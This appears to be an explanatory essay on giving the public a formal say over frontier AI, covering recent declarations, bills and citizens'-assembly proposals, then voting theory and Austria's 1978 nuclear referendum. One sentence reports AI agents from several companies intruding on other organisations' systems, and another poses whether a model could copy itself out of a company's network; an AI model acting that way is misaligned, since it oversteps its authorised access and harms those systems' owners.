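# Public votes and review bodies as oversight of advanced AI: the record from nuclear power, gene research, online platforms and AI companies

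## Current proposals for a public say over advanced AI

Public oversight of advanced AI is the idea that people outside AI companies and government ministries should have a formal say in whether companies build the most capable systems, how fast, and within what limits. Campaigners, political theorists and a few company leaders have proposed ways to arrange this, mostly in 2025 and 2026. The tools they propose predate advanced AI. Governments have held referendums on nuclear power, a city has asked residents to review gene research, and an online platform has let its users vote on its rules.

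Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI able to do most intellectual work about as well as people. Superintelligence means AI far better than people at nearly all of it. Frontier AI means the most capable models at a given time and the companies that build them, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. The differences matter when drafting a ballot question, because a ban on superintelligence would apply to something that does not exist yet, while a slowdown of frontier AI would affect the successors of products that a billion people use.

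### Who decides now

For the most part, executives at AI companies decide what to train, which safety tests a model has to pass and when customers get it. *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now* (Austin, 2026) describes the American arrangement as a handful of executives and officials making high-stakes choices in private, with no political accountability. Its example is Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, who told an interviewer that the world should "accept some bad things happening" for the sake of AI's benefits and people's freedom to use it. Whether or not that is a good trade, nobody elected Altman to make it. *Let the Public Govern AI* (Siu, 2025) similarly criticizes Meta's internal guidelines for its AI, which a small group wrote behind closed doors.

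Elected governments could slow AI development, but the US government has so far declined to do so. In September 2026, after AI agents run by OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had intruded on other organisations' systems, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei called for a slower pace. President Trump told reporters that "whoever wins AI, wins". Hendrix (2026), in *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast*, compared that answer with five national polls from the same year, in which between 55% and 77% of American adults said that AI was moving too fast or should slow down. Each pollster worded the question differently, which probably explains some of the 22-point spread. Frazier (2026), in *Citizens' Assemblies in AI Governance*, concluded that polls can show broad demand for regulation but do little to settle what kind, or who should regulate.

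In *AGI and Democracy*, Lazar and Pascal ask the more basic question of whether democracies should allow the pursuit of AGI at all. Most of the proposals below assume that the public is entitled to answer that question, but they differ a good deal on how the public should do so.

### Four instruments

A referendum is a vote of the whole electorate on a question. It is binding if the law obliges the government to follow the result, and advisory if not. A consultation or survey collects opinions, from a sample or from whoever chooses to reply, and does not bind the organiser. A citizens' assembly is a group of people chosen by lot who hear evidence, deliberate and make recommendations. A review body is a committee or board that examines a technology or project and approves it, blocks it or advises on it.

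Much recent writing on AI and democracy favours the citizens' assembly. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI and Democratic Publics* divides the idea into sortition (the random selection of a group that mirrors the population) and deliberation (reasoned debate within that group). DemocracyNext, an organisation that promotes such assemblies, counts more than 1,000 of them worldwide and concedes that they are slow, expensive and hard to scale. Audrey Tang, formerly Taiwan's digital minister, pointed out in a discussion published by the Ministry of Digital Affairs that even an assembly of 10,000 people from around the world would leave out nearly everybody. Tang wanted other venues for everyone else.

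A referendum has the opposite strengths. Everyone eligible can take part, and none of them has to hear any evidence first.

### A ban that only the public could help to lift

The best-known demand is the Statement on Superintelligence, a single sentence published in October 2025 by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk. It calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is "broad scientific consensus" that developers will do it safely and controllably, and "strong public buy-in". Tens of thousands of people signed it, including researchers and public figures.

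Under the Statement, the ban could be lifted only if both scientists and the public agreed. This would reverse the current default, under which development continues unless somebody stops it. A government that never asked the public would therefore leave the ban in place. But the Statement does not define public buy-in. It does not specify who would be asked, how much support would be needed or how that support would be measured, so one government could point to a poll where another held a referendum.

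*The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), released in March by a coalition that the same institute convened, includes the same two conditions. The coalition's members wrote 33 principles at a series of in-person workshops and then met in New Orleans to ratify them, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Statement of Shared Principles on AI*. The signatories are 313 organisations and more than 900 people, ranging from the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio to Steve Bannon, once Donald Trump's chief strategist.

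Three of the principles concern who should decide. The first requires "democratic support" for any decision about how far AI should change jobs and civic life, and bars companies and governments from settling it by decree. Under the second, before anyone develops a highly autonomous system that may be hard to control, overseers with real authority to prohibit and override must review it. The third bars AI companies from having undue influence over the rules that govern them. It is meant to prevent capture, in which a regulator or review body is steered towards the interests of those it reviews and away from the public's. The signatories leave open who would sit on the review body and who would vote. The AFL-CIO Tech Institute, part of the main American trade union federation, endorsed the spirit of the principles in a separate statement and added that workers must help decide when and how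 companies deploy AI.

The coalition's own poll shows how much can depend on the agenda-setter, whoever chooses the question, wording, options and order. The pollsters asked 1,004 likely voters to choose between two visions set out in *The Pro-Human AI Declaration*. Statement A described humans in charge, children protected, strong privacy rights and companies accountable for harm. Statement B described fast progress, few heavy rules, safety through engineering and real-world testing, and markets deciding what works. Statement A won by 80% to 10%, and the organisers called this a clear public mandate.

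It is unclear which policies the mandate is for, because each option bundled several together. A respondent who wanted both child protection and light rules on research could not choose that combination. The pollsters' narrower question is more useful. On that question, 69% wanted superintelligence prohibited until it is proven safe, a large majority that presumably includes many people who had not thought about the matter before the survey.

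### The ordinary route: an act of Congress

In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in the US Congress. According to the magazine Reason's article *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026), the bill would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain listed "precursor" traits, pause advanced AI development, and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. Reason objects that a list of precursors broad enough to stop superintelligence early may also cover systems already on sale.

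Members of both houses of Congress would vote on the bill, and the public would have its say by electing them, in elections where AI competes with every other issue. If enacted, the bill would have the force of law only within the United States. Congress has not passed it, and the president, who has rejected a slowdown, could veto it. Overriding a veto would take two-thirds of both houses. In November, Casar said a narrower ban on recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI, was a priority for the next Congress.

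### Landemore's three-tier consultation

The Statement does not define "public buy-in", but Hélène Landemore, a political theorist at Yale who specialises in citizens' assemblies, has tried to explain how to get it. In 2023 Landemore, Sorota and Tang argued for assemblies chosen by lot in *Why picking citizens at random could be the best way to govern*. By August 2026 Landemore thought there might be too little time for a full round of them. Her *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance* proposes three tiers that run at different speeds, leading to a "global constitution" for AI.

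The fastest tier would use chatbots. OpenAI passed a billion monthly ChatGPT users in June 2026, Google reported more than 900 million for Gemini, and Meta about a billion for its assistant. The companies would use their models to ask these people what they want AI to do for them, what it should never be allowed to do, and who should govern it. Other models would condense the answers into an interim draft within months, broken down by region so that real disagreements stay visible. Landemore expects Western answers to emphasize privacy and precaution, and answers from Africa and India to emphasize development and control over data more often.

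The next stage would be live online deliberation, with AI systems acting only as facilitators. Participants would argue with one another, test the draft and replace parts of it. The last and slowest stage would begin with local and national citizens' assemblies in every country, combined with referendums where possible. A global citizens' assembly would then have the power to ratify, amend or replace everything done so far. Landemore proposes that the United Nations convene it. Citizens' Track on AI, a campaign to put community assemblies and global citizen deliberation into international AI governance, has done some groundwork. It sent recommendations for the UN's next dialogue on the subject in July 2026 and was designing a toolkit for local assemblies that September.

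Landemore compares the force of the resulting document to that of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. No court can enforce the declaration, but governments and campaigners cite it, and states that flout it suffer some damage to their reputation. Countries that refused to take part would also risk exclusion from joint safety research and from favourable deals on chips and computing power.

The fast tier is the weakest part of the plan, and Landemore acknowledges several of its faults. Chatbot users are a self-selected group, and the models that summarise their answers are not neutral. Landemore cites an Economist investigation that compared 25 frontier models with survey respondents in 88 countries. It found that the models' apparent values were often more extreme than the average person's, and in some cases more secular or individualist than those of any society. It is also hard to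 trace how a model turned a hundred million answers into a paragraph. Weinberg (2026), writing for the Carnegie Endowment, doubts that democratic institutions currently have the capacity to govern AI-assisted deliberation.

Landemore replies that early constitutions also began with serious exclusions. Men wrote them for men, and later generations built on them and corrected the fault. The comparison is not very reassuring, because those corrections took generations and the whole case for a fast tier is that there may be only a few years. The companies that would run it have some experience with smaller surveys and forums, but they also have the most at stake in the answers and would own the channel, the models and the data. Landemore relies on the UN to ensure that a process that starts with companies does not end up belonging to them.

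### A citizens' assembly as witness

A month later Landemore took up a narrower question, this time with Tang. In late July more than 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies had signed an open letter, Pacing the Frontier. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", according to the text a speaker read out in SayIt's *2026-07-31 Civic Wave* (2026). On 12 September Amodei promised outside evaluators lasting access to Anthropic's systems, and Altman soon made the same pledge for OpenAI.

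Landemore and Tang (2026) argue in *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* that such promises cannot end the race, because companies are competing with each other inside a larger race between the United States and China. American companies and officials use the larger race as an excuse to resist binding rules, saying the rules would let China win.

Landemore and Tang think this is a stag hunt, though people often describe it as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by defecting whatever the other does. In Rousseau's parable, hunters can catch a stag only if all of them hold their posts. If one leaves to catch a hare, a small but certain meal, the rest go hungry. Every hunter prefers the stag and settles for a hare only after losing faith in the others.

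Some made-up numbers show what hangs on the difference. Each figure is what one side gets, depending on its own choice and its rival's.

| This side's choice | Rival paces itself | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Pace itself | 3 | 0 |
| Race, if the game is a stag hunt | 2 | 1 |
| Race, if the game is a prisoner's dilemma | 4 | 1 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, racing always gives the higher payoff: 4 rather than 3 if the rival holds back, and 1 rather than 0 if the rival races. In the stag hunt, the best response to a rival who holds back is to hold back too, so the choice depends on how likely that seems. If the probability is *p*, holding back is worth 3*p* on average and racing is worth 2*p* + (1 − *p*), which is 1 + *p*. Holding back is better when *p* is above one half. If being left behind is a disaster, worth −4 instead of 0, the threshold rises to five in six, so rivals with a great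 deal to lose need to be much more confident that the other will hold back.

Landemore and Tang propose assurance as the remedy and see no need for a world authority with coercive powers. Assurance requires verification and a witness whom all the parties believe. Outside evaluators could supply the verification, but they currently make poor witnesses. AI companies engage them and define the risk thresholds they apply, so a rival government has little reason to trust the results. The witness should be a citizens' assembly that reflects the diversity of the world's people and answers to neither the AI companies nor any single state. It would deliberate on the pace of frontier AI, and its influence would come from the parties' trust in it. Its members would still depend on evaluators for the technical facts.

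The argument depends on which game the two governments think they are playing. *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)* (Martin and Kelly, 2026) agrees that mutual restraint is the rational choice for each state. *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI* (Wagman, 2026) adds the condition that each side must be confident that the other is constrained too, and looks for that confidence in shared warning signs and enforceable brakes. But a president who says that whoever wins AI wins seems to value the lead above a joint slowdown (a 4 in the bottom row). A trusted witness can raise each side's confidence in the other's restraint (*p*), but no value of *p* is high enough to persuade someone with that preference. An assembly would have to change that person's mind, or the voters', about what winning is worth.

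The pace of AI development also involves more than one question. In SayIt's *2026-09-21 BS-TBS Hōdō 1930 Interview Summary* (2026), Tang compared AI tools to means of transport, from bicycles to rockets. Tang said that translation and other uses known to be safe should keep accelerating, and that computing power meant for systems no one can understand should go to those uses instead. An assembly asked only whether AI should develop faster or slower could not recommend this.

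### Too slow, too technical, too easy to ignore

Even supporters of citizens' assemblies tend to concede that they are slow. Leicht and Singer (2026), in *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?*, observe that most institutions, including governments, cannot keep up with AI's progress. An assembly takes months to recruit and brief. Landemore's tiers would give a rough result soon and better ones if time allows. Xiyue's *What an AI Citizens' Assembly Should—and Should Not—Decide* (2026) suggests that an assembly could meet before any emergency and set the bounds within which officials may then act quickly. Afterwards, an assembly could judge whether they had acted legitimately. This seems the better answer for fast-moving incidents, provided that someone foresaw that kind of incident.

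To deal with the technical difficulty, Xiyue would have experts diagnose what went wrong with a system and citizens decide questions of values and acceptable risk. These tasks are hard to separate in practice. Whether a 10% chance of catastrophe is tolerable is a question of values, but specialists dispute whether the chance is 10% or far smaller, and citizens would have to get the number from one of them. Another proposal, *Earning a Social License for Transformative AI* in Tech Policy Press, would give a council of 100 representative Americans three months of briefing before a two-year term, in which they would select three "constitutions" for AI from a pool of candidates. Experts from government and industry would compile the briefing, and frontier companies would supply some of the candidate constitutions. The members would know more than the average voter, but much of their knowledge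 would come from companies whose constitutions they were considering.

Tang describes an example from Taiwan. In 2024, when scammers were using AI to impersonate people in online advertisements, the government sent text messages to 200,000 random numbers asking what to do. It then chose a statistically representative group of 447 people. Tang recalls that they deliberated at tables of ten, where an idea went forward only if its author had persuaded the other nine. A language model combined the proposals from 44 rooms into one package. By Tang's account, 85% of the members agreed with the package and the rest could live with it, several parties in the legislature then supported it, and impersonation advertisements fell by 94% within a year. The example is encouraging about the public's speed and competence, though the account is the organiser's own. Fake advertisements are also an easier subject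 than superintelligence, because people had seen them, almost nobody favoured them, and one country's legislature could act on its own.

The frontier race lacks that last advantage, so the rival state is the hardest objection. Landemore's threatened exclusions would hurt countries that buy their chips and computing power from others, but they would hurt the United States much less because American companies design most of the leading chips. Tang (2026), in *There is still time to reset the AI Doomsday Clock*, accepts that under voluntary pledges whoever stops first lets an unconstrained rival pull ahead, and points to the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 agreement to phase out ozone-depleting chemicals. Companies switched refrigerants once there was a fixed end date. The protocol is a good precedent for international rules but a weaker one for citizens' assemblies, because governments negotiated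 it and it bound them as a treaty, while Landemore's constitution would lack that kind of force.

### Five questions for the historical cases

None of the global schemes has been tried on frontier AI. The instruments behind them have a record elsewhere, and nine cases make up the evidence here, from Austria's 1978 referendum on nuclear power to the local votes on American data centres in November 2026. The same five questions apply to each:

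- Who could decide? A binding referendum and an opinion poll can produce identical percentages, and only one of them obliges anybody to do anything.
- How many took part? The share matters as well as the count, because a million votes is a landslide in a small country and a rounding error on a large platform.
- What did they know? Assembly members sit through evidence. Voters may have seen an advertisement.
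- Who set the question? The two bundled visions in the Pro-Human poll are a mild example of what an agenda-setter can do.
- Did the result hold? Governments can delay, courts can overturn and later electorates can change their minds. A citizens' assembly has a particular weakness here, since its members go home once they have reported, and somebody else has to defend what they decided.

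## What collective choice theory predicts about votes on risky technology

Social choice theory is the mathematical study of how the votes or preferences of many people turn into one decision. Its first important results, from France in the 1780s, bear on three of the questions just listed: how many people took part, what they knew and who set the question. The theory isn't specific to technology, but it helps predict when a bigger electorate will make a better decision about a reactor or an AI moratorium, and when whoever drafts the ballot will have more influence on the result than the voters.

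### When a majority is likely to be right

In 1785 the Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician and philosopher, worked out how often a majority reaches the right verdict. Suppose that *n* people vote on two options, one of which is correct. Let *n* be odd, so that there are no ties, and let each person be right with probability *p*. The probability that the majority is right is then

*P* = Σ C(*n*, *k*) × *p*ᵏ × (1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, added up for every *k* from (*n* + 1)/2 to *n*.

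Here *k* is the number of people who vote correctly, and C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* people out of *n*. With three voters who are each right 55% of the time, all three are right 16.6% of the time and exactly two are right 40.8% of the time. The majority is therefore right about 57% of the time, slightly more often than any one voter. With 101 such voters, the majority is right about 84% of the time.

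Condorcet's jury theorem generalises this. If voters all have the same probability of being right, above one half, and their successes and failures are independent, then a majority vote becomes more reliable as the group grows, and its reliability approaches certainty. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Jury Theorems*, a majority becomes more than 80% reliable with 17 voters who are each right 60% of the time, 71 who are right 55% of the time, or 1,771 who are right 51% of the time. This is a serious argument for asking the public, because people who are each right only slightly more than half the time can together be more reliable than a good specialist.

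Under the same formula, however, a large electorate amplifies a slight tendency to be wrong as much as a slight tendency to be right. If each of the 101 voters is right only 45% of the time, the majority is right about 16% of the time. With 9,999 voters, the majority is right 97.7% of the time if each voter is right 51% of the time, and 2.3% of the time if each is right 49% of the time.

### Shared evidence and shared mistakes

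Someone who knows nothing about a yes-or-no question and guesses will be right half the time on average. Voters who do worse than that generally believe something false. When many of them believe the same false thing, they have often learned it from the same source, which violates the Condorcet jury theorem's assumption that voters judge independently.

A secret ballot does not make voters' errors independent. Franz Dietrich and Kai Spiekermann note in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) that two voters who never meet can still make the same mistake because they have read the same reports, learned the same concepts or trusted the same method. If one is wrong, the other is more likely to be wrong too. *Epistemic Democracy With Defensible Premises* gives the example of economic advisers in 2007, who relied on the same theories and the same apparently safe bank balance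 sheets. Consulting more of them would not have made their collective judgment much more reliable.

An invented example shows how large the effect can be. Suppose the information in circulation is sound five times in eight, and each voter is then right with probability 0.7. The other three times it is misleading, and the probability falls to 0.3. Voters are still right 55% of the time on average, as before. But a majority of 101 is now right only about 62.5% of the time, down from 84%, because it is nearly always right when the information is sound and wrong when it is misleading. Increasing the number of voters to ten million would not improve this. In a large electorate, the winning side would also get about 70% of the vote whether it was right or wrong, so a landslide would not be evidence of a good decision.

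Varied news sources help a majority reach the right answer, up to a point. If ten million people took their opinions from 101 news outlets with equal audiences, and each outlet was independently right 55% of the time, their majority vote would be exactly as reliable as that of 101 independent voters with the same accuracy. AI may reduce that variety. *Democracy in the Era of Artificial Intelligence* (Pournaras, Majumdar and colleagues, 2026) lists deepfakes, social bots and personalised feeds among the things that can weaken the information voters share, and AI fact-checking among the remedies.

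The problem also affects citizens' assemblies and expert committees. Dietrich and List (2004) argue in *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence* that in many expert panels, and perhaps in every courtroom, all members see the same evidence. Extra members can improve the group's interpretation of that evidence but cannot add to it. Deliberation makes members better informed, but it also makes their views more alike. That is probably worthwhile if the briefing is sound, but it means that who compiles the briefing can matter more than how many people receive it.

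If competence varies, a small expert body may judge more accurately than a large electorate, because each less competent voter lowers the average. The philosopher David Estlund accepts that some people judge better than others, but objects to giving them power for that reason, because nobody can identify them beyond reasonable doubt. His objection is especially strong for frontier AI, because many of the people who know the systems best work for the companies that build them, and so have the same evidence and incentives.

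### Questions of fact and clashes of values

The jury theorem applies only to questions with a correct answer that does not depend on the vote, such as whether a reactor design will leak within forty years or whether a given AI model can copy itself out of a company's network. People who know all the same facts may still disagree about how much unemployment a new medicine is worth, without any of them being mistaken. On a question like that, more voters give a better count of what people want, but they don't make the result more likely to be correct, because there is no correct answer.

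Some philosophers think moral questions do have correct answers. Dietrich and Spiekermann point out that the theorem could then apply to moral questions too, even if the answers came from earlier agreement within a society. Someone would still have to show that voters tend to get these questions right.

Votes on technology usually combine two things: how likely people think a disaster is and how much risk they would accept. Suppose one voter thinks AI has a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe and will not accept any chance at all. Another thinks the chance is 20% and would accept 30% for the sake of the benefits. The first votes for a pause and the second votes to continue, although the second thinks a catastrophe is 20 times as likely. Someone who saw only the count of yes and no votes could not work out either voter's estimate of the risk or how much risk they would accept.

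### A cycle with three options

Where values clash, a majority may not have a consistent preference at all. Condorcet discovered this too. Suppose that an electorate has three options for frontier AI: ban it, pause it or let it continue. The voters fall into three blocs:

| Share of voters | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35% | Ban | Pause | Continue |
| 33% | Pause | Continue | Ban |
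| 32% | Continue | Ban | Pause |

Voters in the last bloc might prefer a ban to a pause because they think that a pause in one country would hand the lead to a rival, whereas a ban would at least come with a treaty. Although each voter's ranking is consistent, the majority's preferences form a cycle. The majority prefers a ban to a pause by 67% to 33%, a pause to continuing by 68% to 32%, and continuing to a ban by 65% to 35%. Whichever option wins, about two-thirds of the voters would have preferred one particular alternative.

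If the government holds two votes, with the winner of the first going on to face the remaining option, the order decides everything:

| First vote | Second vote | Final result |
|---|---|---|
| Ban beats pause, 67–33 | Continue beats ban, 65–35 | Continue |
| Pause beats continue, 68–32 | Ban beats pause, 67–33 | Ban |
| Continue beats ban, 65–35 | Pause beats continue, 68–32 | Pause |

In each order, the option held back until the second vote wins. An agenda-setter who knew the blocs' preferences could therefore choose the policy without tampering with any ballots, and then announce that nearly two-thirds of the public, or more, had supported it.

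Most referendums offer only two options, so the agenda-setter gets the same power by choosing which option to leave off. In this example, putting all three on one ballot, as Sweden did for nuclear power in 1980, would let a ban win with 35% of the vote although 65% would rather continue. The blocs are invented, and a real electorate would include people with all six possible rankings. Those rankings may or may not produce a cycle, and a single vote between two options cannot show whether they do.

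### Arrow's theorem and tactical voting

One might hope that a cleverer voting rule would solve the problem. Kenneth Arrow, an American economist, proved in 1951 that no rule based on rankings can solve it in every case. Michael Morreau sets out the modern version in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem* (2014). When there are at least three options, no method of turning the rankings of a finite group of people into a collective ranking can meet all five of these conditions:

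- *Unrestricted domain.* The method works for every possible combination of individual rankings.
- *Social ordering.* The result is always a consistent ranking, perhaps with ties, and never a cycle.
- *Weak Pareto.* If everybody strictly prefers one option to another, so does the collective ranking.
- *Non-dictatorship.* There is no person whose strict preferences the collective ranking follows in every case, whatever the others want.
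- *Independence of irrelevant alternatives.* If everybody's preferences between two options stay the same, the collective ranking of those two stays the same, whatever people think of the other options.

Majority voting on each pair of options meets the last three conditions, but it can produce cycles. The Borda count, in which voters give points to options by rank, avoids cycles but violates the independence condition. In the example, if a first choice gets two points, a second gets one and a third gets none, then for every hundred voters ban gets 102 points, pause 101 and continue 97. Suppose a badly drafted version of the pause is added, and every voter ranks it just below the pause itself. With four options, a first choice gets three points, a second two, a third one and a fourth none. Adding the option makes the pause win, with 201 points to the ban's 169.

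Arrow's theorem rules out a voting method that works for every possible set of rankings, but many actual sets cause no trouble. The political scientist William Riker therefore read too much into the theorem when he concluded from it that government by the will of the people is an illusion. The theorem also does not apply to a choice between two options, but somebody first has to reduce the possible policies to two, and Arrow's problem returns at that step.

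Voters can also change the outcome by voting strategically. Under the first order in the table, honest voting lets development continue, which is the worst result for the 35% who want a ban. If they instead vote for the pause over the ban in the first round, the pause wins that round and then beats continuing, which gives them their second choice.

Gibbard (1973), in *Manipulation of Voting Schemes*, and Mark Satterthwaite independently proved that opportunities for tactical voting are almost unavoidable. Endriss (2024), in *Strategic Manipulation in Voting*, gives the exact conditions. If a rule always picks a single winner, leaves nothing to chance and has at least three options that could each win under some set of votes, then either it is a dictatorship, meaning one voter's top choice always wins, or a voter can sometimes get a better result by misreporting their preferences. Two-option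 votes and lotteries are exceptions. In a national vote, one person's tactics almost never change the result, so the theorem matters mostly for organised groups that can move many votes at once.

### When opinions lie on one line

In 1948 the Scottish economist Duncan Black proved that majority votes between pairs of options always produce a consistent ranking if the number of voters is odd and their preferences are single-peaked. Preferences are single-peaked when the options can be placed on a line, the same one for everybody, on which each voter has a favourite point and likes options less the further they lie from it in either direction. The winner is the favourite of the median voter, who has as many voters' favourites on one side as on the other.

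In the example, the natural line runs from continue through pause to ban. Only the third bloc doesn't fit, because it ranks the pause last. If it ranked the pause second, the pause would beat a ban by 65% to 35% and continuing by 68% to 32%, so it would win whatever the order of the votes. Morreau (2025), in *Notes to Arrow's Theorem*, adds that no rearrangement of the line makes rankings that form this kind of cycle single-peaked. With three options, this is because nobody with single-peaked preferences ranks the middle option last, and here every option comes last for some bloc.

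Views on AI might fit on one line when the question is about an amount, such as how many months a pause should last or how much computing power a company may use before it needs a licence. A person who wants a twelve-month pause will normally prefer ten months to two. Views will probably fit less well if the question also covers which uses to restrict, who enforces the rules and whether China takes part. For example, Tang's proposal to speed up translation while holding back systems no one can understand does not fit on a line from fast to slow.

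Deliberation may help people see a question in the same terms even if they still disagree about the answer. Morreau cites evidence from List and colleagues that deliberation sometimes brings preferences closer to being single-peaked. This is a separate but modest argument for citizens' assemblies, because it depends on the question having a natural scale.

Another possible remedy is to require more than a simple majority. Caplin and Nalebuff (1991), in *Aggregation and Social Choice*, showed that when options differ on several dimensions, a 64% rule can restore a stable winner, under conditions that roughly amount to opinion clustering around a centre. The three blocs do not cluster this way, and all their majorities exceed 64%, so the cycle would survive. A 70% rule would stop it, but only because no option could then defeat any other. The policy already in force would stay, so the choice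 of default would decide the outcome. Current American policy and the Statement on Superintelligence have opposite defaults.

### Why voters may choose not to know

Cycles and tactics would matter even if every voter had studied the issue, but most will not. The economist Anthony Downs explained why in *An Economic Theory of Political Action in a Democracy* (1957), which compares what a voter gains from political information with the effort, mainly time, of getting it. The gain is how much better off the voter would be if the right side won, multiplied by the chance that this one vote decides the result.

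A single vote is very unlikely to decide a large election. *What Is the Probability Your Vote Will Make a Difference?* (Gelman, Silver and Edlin, 2012) estimated that an American had on average a 1 in 60 million chance of deciding the 2008 presidential election, and about a 1 in 10 million chance in the states where a vote counted most. The odds are better in smaller electorates, but still poor. *The Empirical Frequency of a Pivotal Vote* found that about one in every 100,000 votes in US congressional elections, and one in 15,000 in state legislative elections, went to a candidate who tied or won by a single vote.

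Suppose the right decision on AI is worth $10,000 to a voter who has a 1 in 10 million chance of deciding the referendum. The expected gain from voting correctly is a tenth of a cent. If the right decision is worth a million dollars, the gain is ten cents, still too little to justify an evening reading a technical report. Downs concluded that it is "irrational for most citizens to acquire political information for purposes of voting". This is called rational ignorance, and it can apply to intelligent voters who care about the outcome. People still pick up information they don't have to seek out, from conversation, newspapers or the radio.

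Downs allowed for exceptions. Some people enjoy politics, some expect a very close result, and others need information to persuade voters or lobby the government. Downs worried most about the persuaders and lobbyists, because they can sway uncertain voters with a biased selection of true facts, and because doing so costs money, so people with equal votes no longer have equal influence. A frontier AI company with billions of dollars at stake in a ballot has a strong incentive to pay for research and advertising that voters have little reason to check.

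A vote can still reach the right answer when most voters are ignorant, because random guesses tend to cancel out and a well-informed minority can decide the result. Voters may also use shortcuts, such as a trusted group's endorsement. The greater danger is that persuaders reduce the average voter's chance of choosing correctly to below one half. By Condorcet's formula, a large electorate will then probably make the wrong choice.

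Another reply to Downs concerns what voters care about. *A new argument for estimating the probability that your vote will be decisive* (Toby Ord, 2024) gives a short proof that the chance of deciding a single national count cannot be much lower than one divided by the number of voters, if neither side is certain to win and the likely vote shares form a distribution with one peak. The total benefit of the right decision grows with the number of people it affects, which roughly offsets the small chance of being decisive. For a voter who cares about everyone, the expected benefit of voting correctly is therefore close to the benefit of the right decision to an average citizen. In the paper's example that is about $10,000, enough to justify a good deal of reading. Since an AI catastrophe would affect everyone, such a voter has unusually strong reasons to study AI, at least if study makes a correct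 vote more likely. How many voters think this way is an empirical question.

### Social choice inside an AI system

Most of this theory is more than fifty years old. Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues (2026), in *AI of the People, by the People, for the People*, have recently applied it to the control of AI. They treat an AI system as a voting rule. For a request *X* and the stated preferences *P*₁ to *P*ₙ of everyone with a stake in the system, it produces an output *Y*:

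*f*(*X*, *P*₁, …, *P*ₙ) = *Y*

In one example, a chatbot advises school students on university courses. The education authorities want it to cover public and private institutions, parents want it to include scholarships, and each university wants to feature prominently. Researchers can test the chatbot as they would test a voting rule. They can check whether it ever chooses an answer when everybody prefers another available one, and whether anyone ends up worse off by stating a preference than by staying silent, which theorists call the no-show paradox. The paradox can also occur in referendums where the result counts only if enough people take part, because opponents may do better by staying at home than by voting no.

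AI systems are too unpredictable to pass such tests every time, so Bachmann and colleagues propose measuring how often the systems fail. They also show that equal treatment is too weak a test by itself, because a system that ignores everyone, as many current products do, treats everyone equally.

Their more useful proposal for risky technology is to let the public decide whether a system may be built at all. The public could vote yes or no, or it could set conditions in advance that bind the developer, such as a maximum error rate or level of bias. When a condition is a single number, they recommend rules based on the median. If five groups would accept error rates of 0%, 1%, 2%, 5% and 20%, the median is 2% and the average is 5.6%. If the last group exaggerates and demands 50%, the average rises to 11.6% but the median stays at 2%. This applies Black's result, and it also avoids the strategic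 voting described in Gibbard's, because when preferences are single-peaked nobody can move the median towards their own favourite by exaggerating.

Safety can't be reduced to a single number, so voters would first have to choose what to measure. Bachmann and colleagues know of no method that chooses the measures and the thresholds together. They also leave open how people without technical expertise could express meaningful preferences about them, which is Downs's problem again. Their scheme assumes a separate permission for each use. That suits a program that filters job applications, but it is harder to apply to a frontier model with a billion users, whose worst risks may not be tied to any particular use.

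### What to check in a real vote

Each result suggests something to look for in the record of an actual vote:

| Result | What to check |
|---|---|
| Jury theorem | Whether the question had a factual answer, and whether voters had several independent sources or all relied on one |
| Voting cycles | Which options the agenda-setter left off, whether any of them could have beaten the winner, and which option entered last if there was a series of votes |
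| Arrow's theorem | With three or more options, whether the winner would change if a minor option dropped out |
| Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem | Whether campaigners urged supporters to vote for something other than their favourite |
| Single-peaked preferences | Whether the options formed a natural scale, and whether any large group preferred both ends to the middle |
| Rational ignorance | How many people voted, how much each had at stake, and who paid for the information that reached them |

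## National votes on nuclear power in Austria, Sweden, Italy and Switzerland

Few technologies have gone to a national vote as often as nuclear power. Like frontier AI, nuclear reactors offer large benefits and carry a risk of disaster that specialists estimate very differently. But reactors are much easier to ban than frontier AI, because they take years to build, are impossible to hide and need a state licence to run. If referendums can stop any technology, they should therefore be able to stop nuclear power.

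### Austria: a finished plant that never ran

Austria's first nuclear power station, at Zwentendorf on the Danube upstream of Vienna, was complete by 1978. The Socialist chancellor, Bruno Kreisky, had a majority in parliament and could have let it start operating. But opposition was growing, some of it inside his own party. The government had organised public debates between scientists in 1976 and 1977 to inform people about nuclear power, and many people learned from them that the scientists disagreed.

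So Kreisky's party passed a law that allowed the peaceful use of nuclear power, and the start-up of Zwentendorf in particular, and made the law subject to a referendum. The vote was binding because the law could not take effect without a majority.

On 5 November 1978, Austrians rejected the law by 1,606,777 votes to 1,576,709, or 50.47% to 49.53%, on a turnout of 64%. The margin of 30,068 votes was less than half the number of blank and spoiled ballots. The plant would have opened if about 15,000 voters had switched sides.

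Shortly before the vote, Kreisky had hinted that he might resign if the law failed, so voters could also treat it as a vote on his future. Many supporters of the conservative People's Party, the main opposition, liked nuclear power, but the party opposed the start-up law on safety grounds, and its voters now had a chance to bring down a chancellor who had beaten them three times. Socialists who disliked the reactor had a reason to vote for it anyway. The hint therefore moved votes in both directions, and it is impossible to tell from the totals which effect was larger. The margin was so small that even a slight difference between the two could have decided the result.

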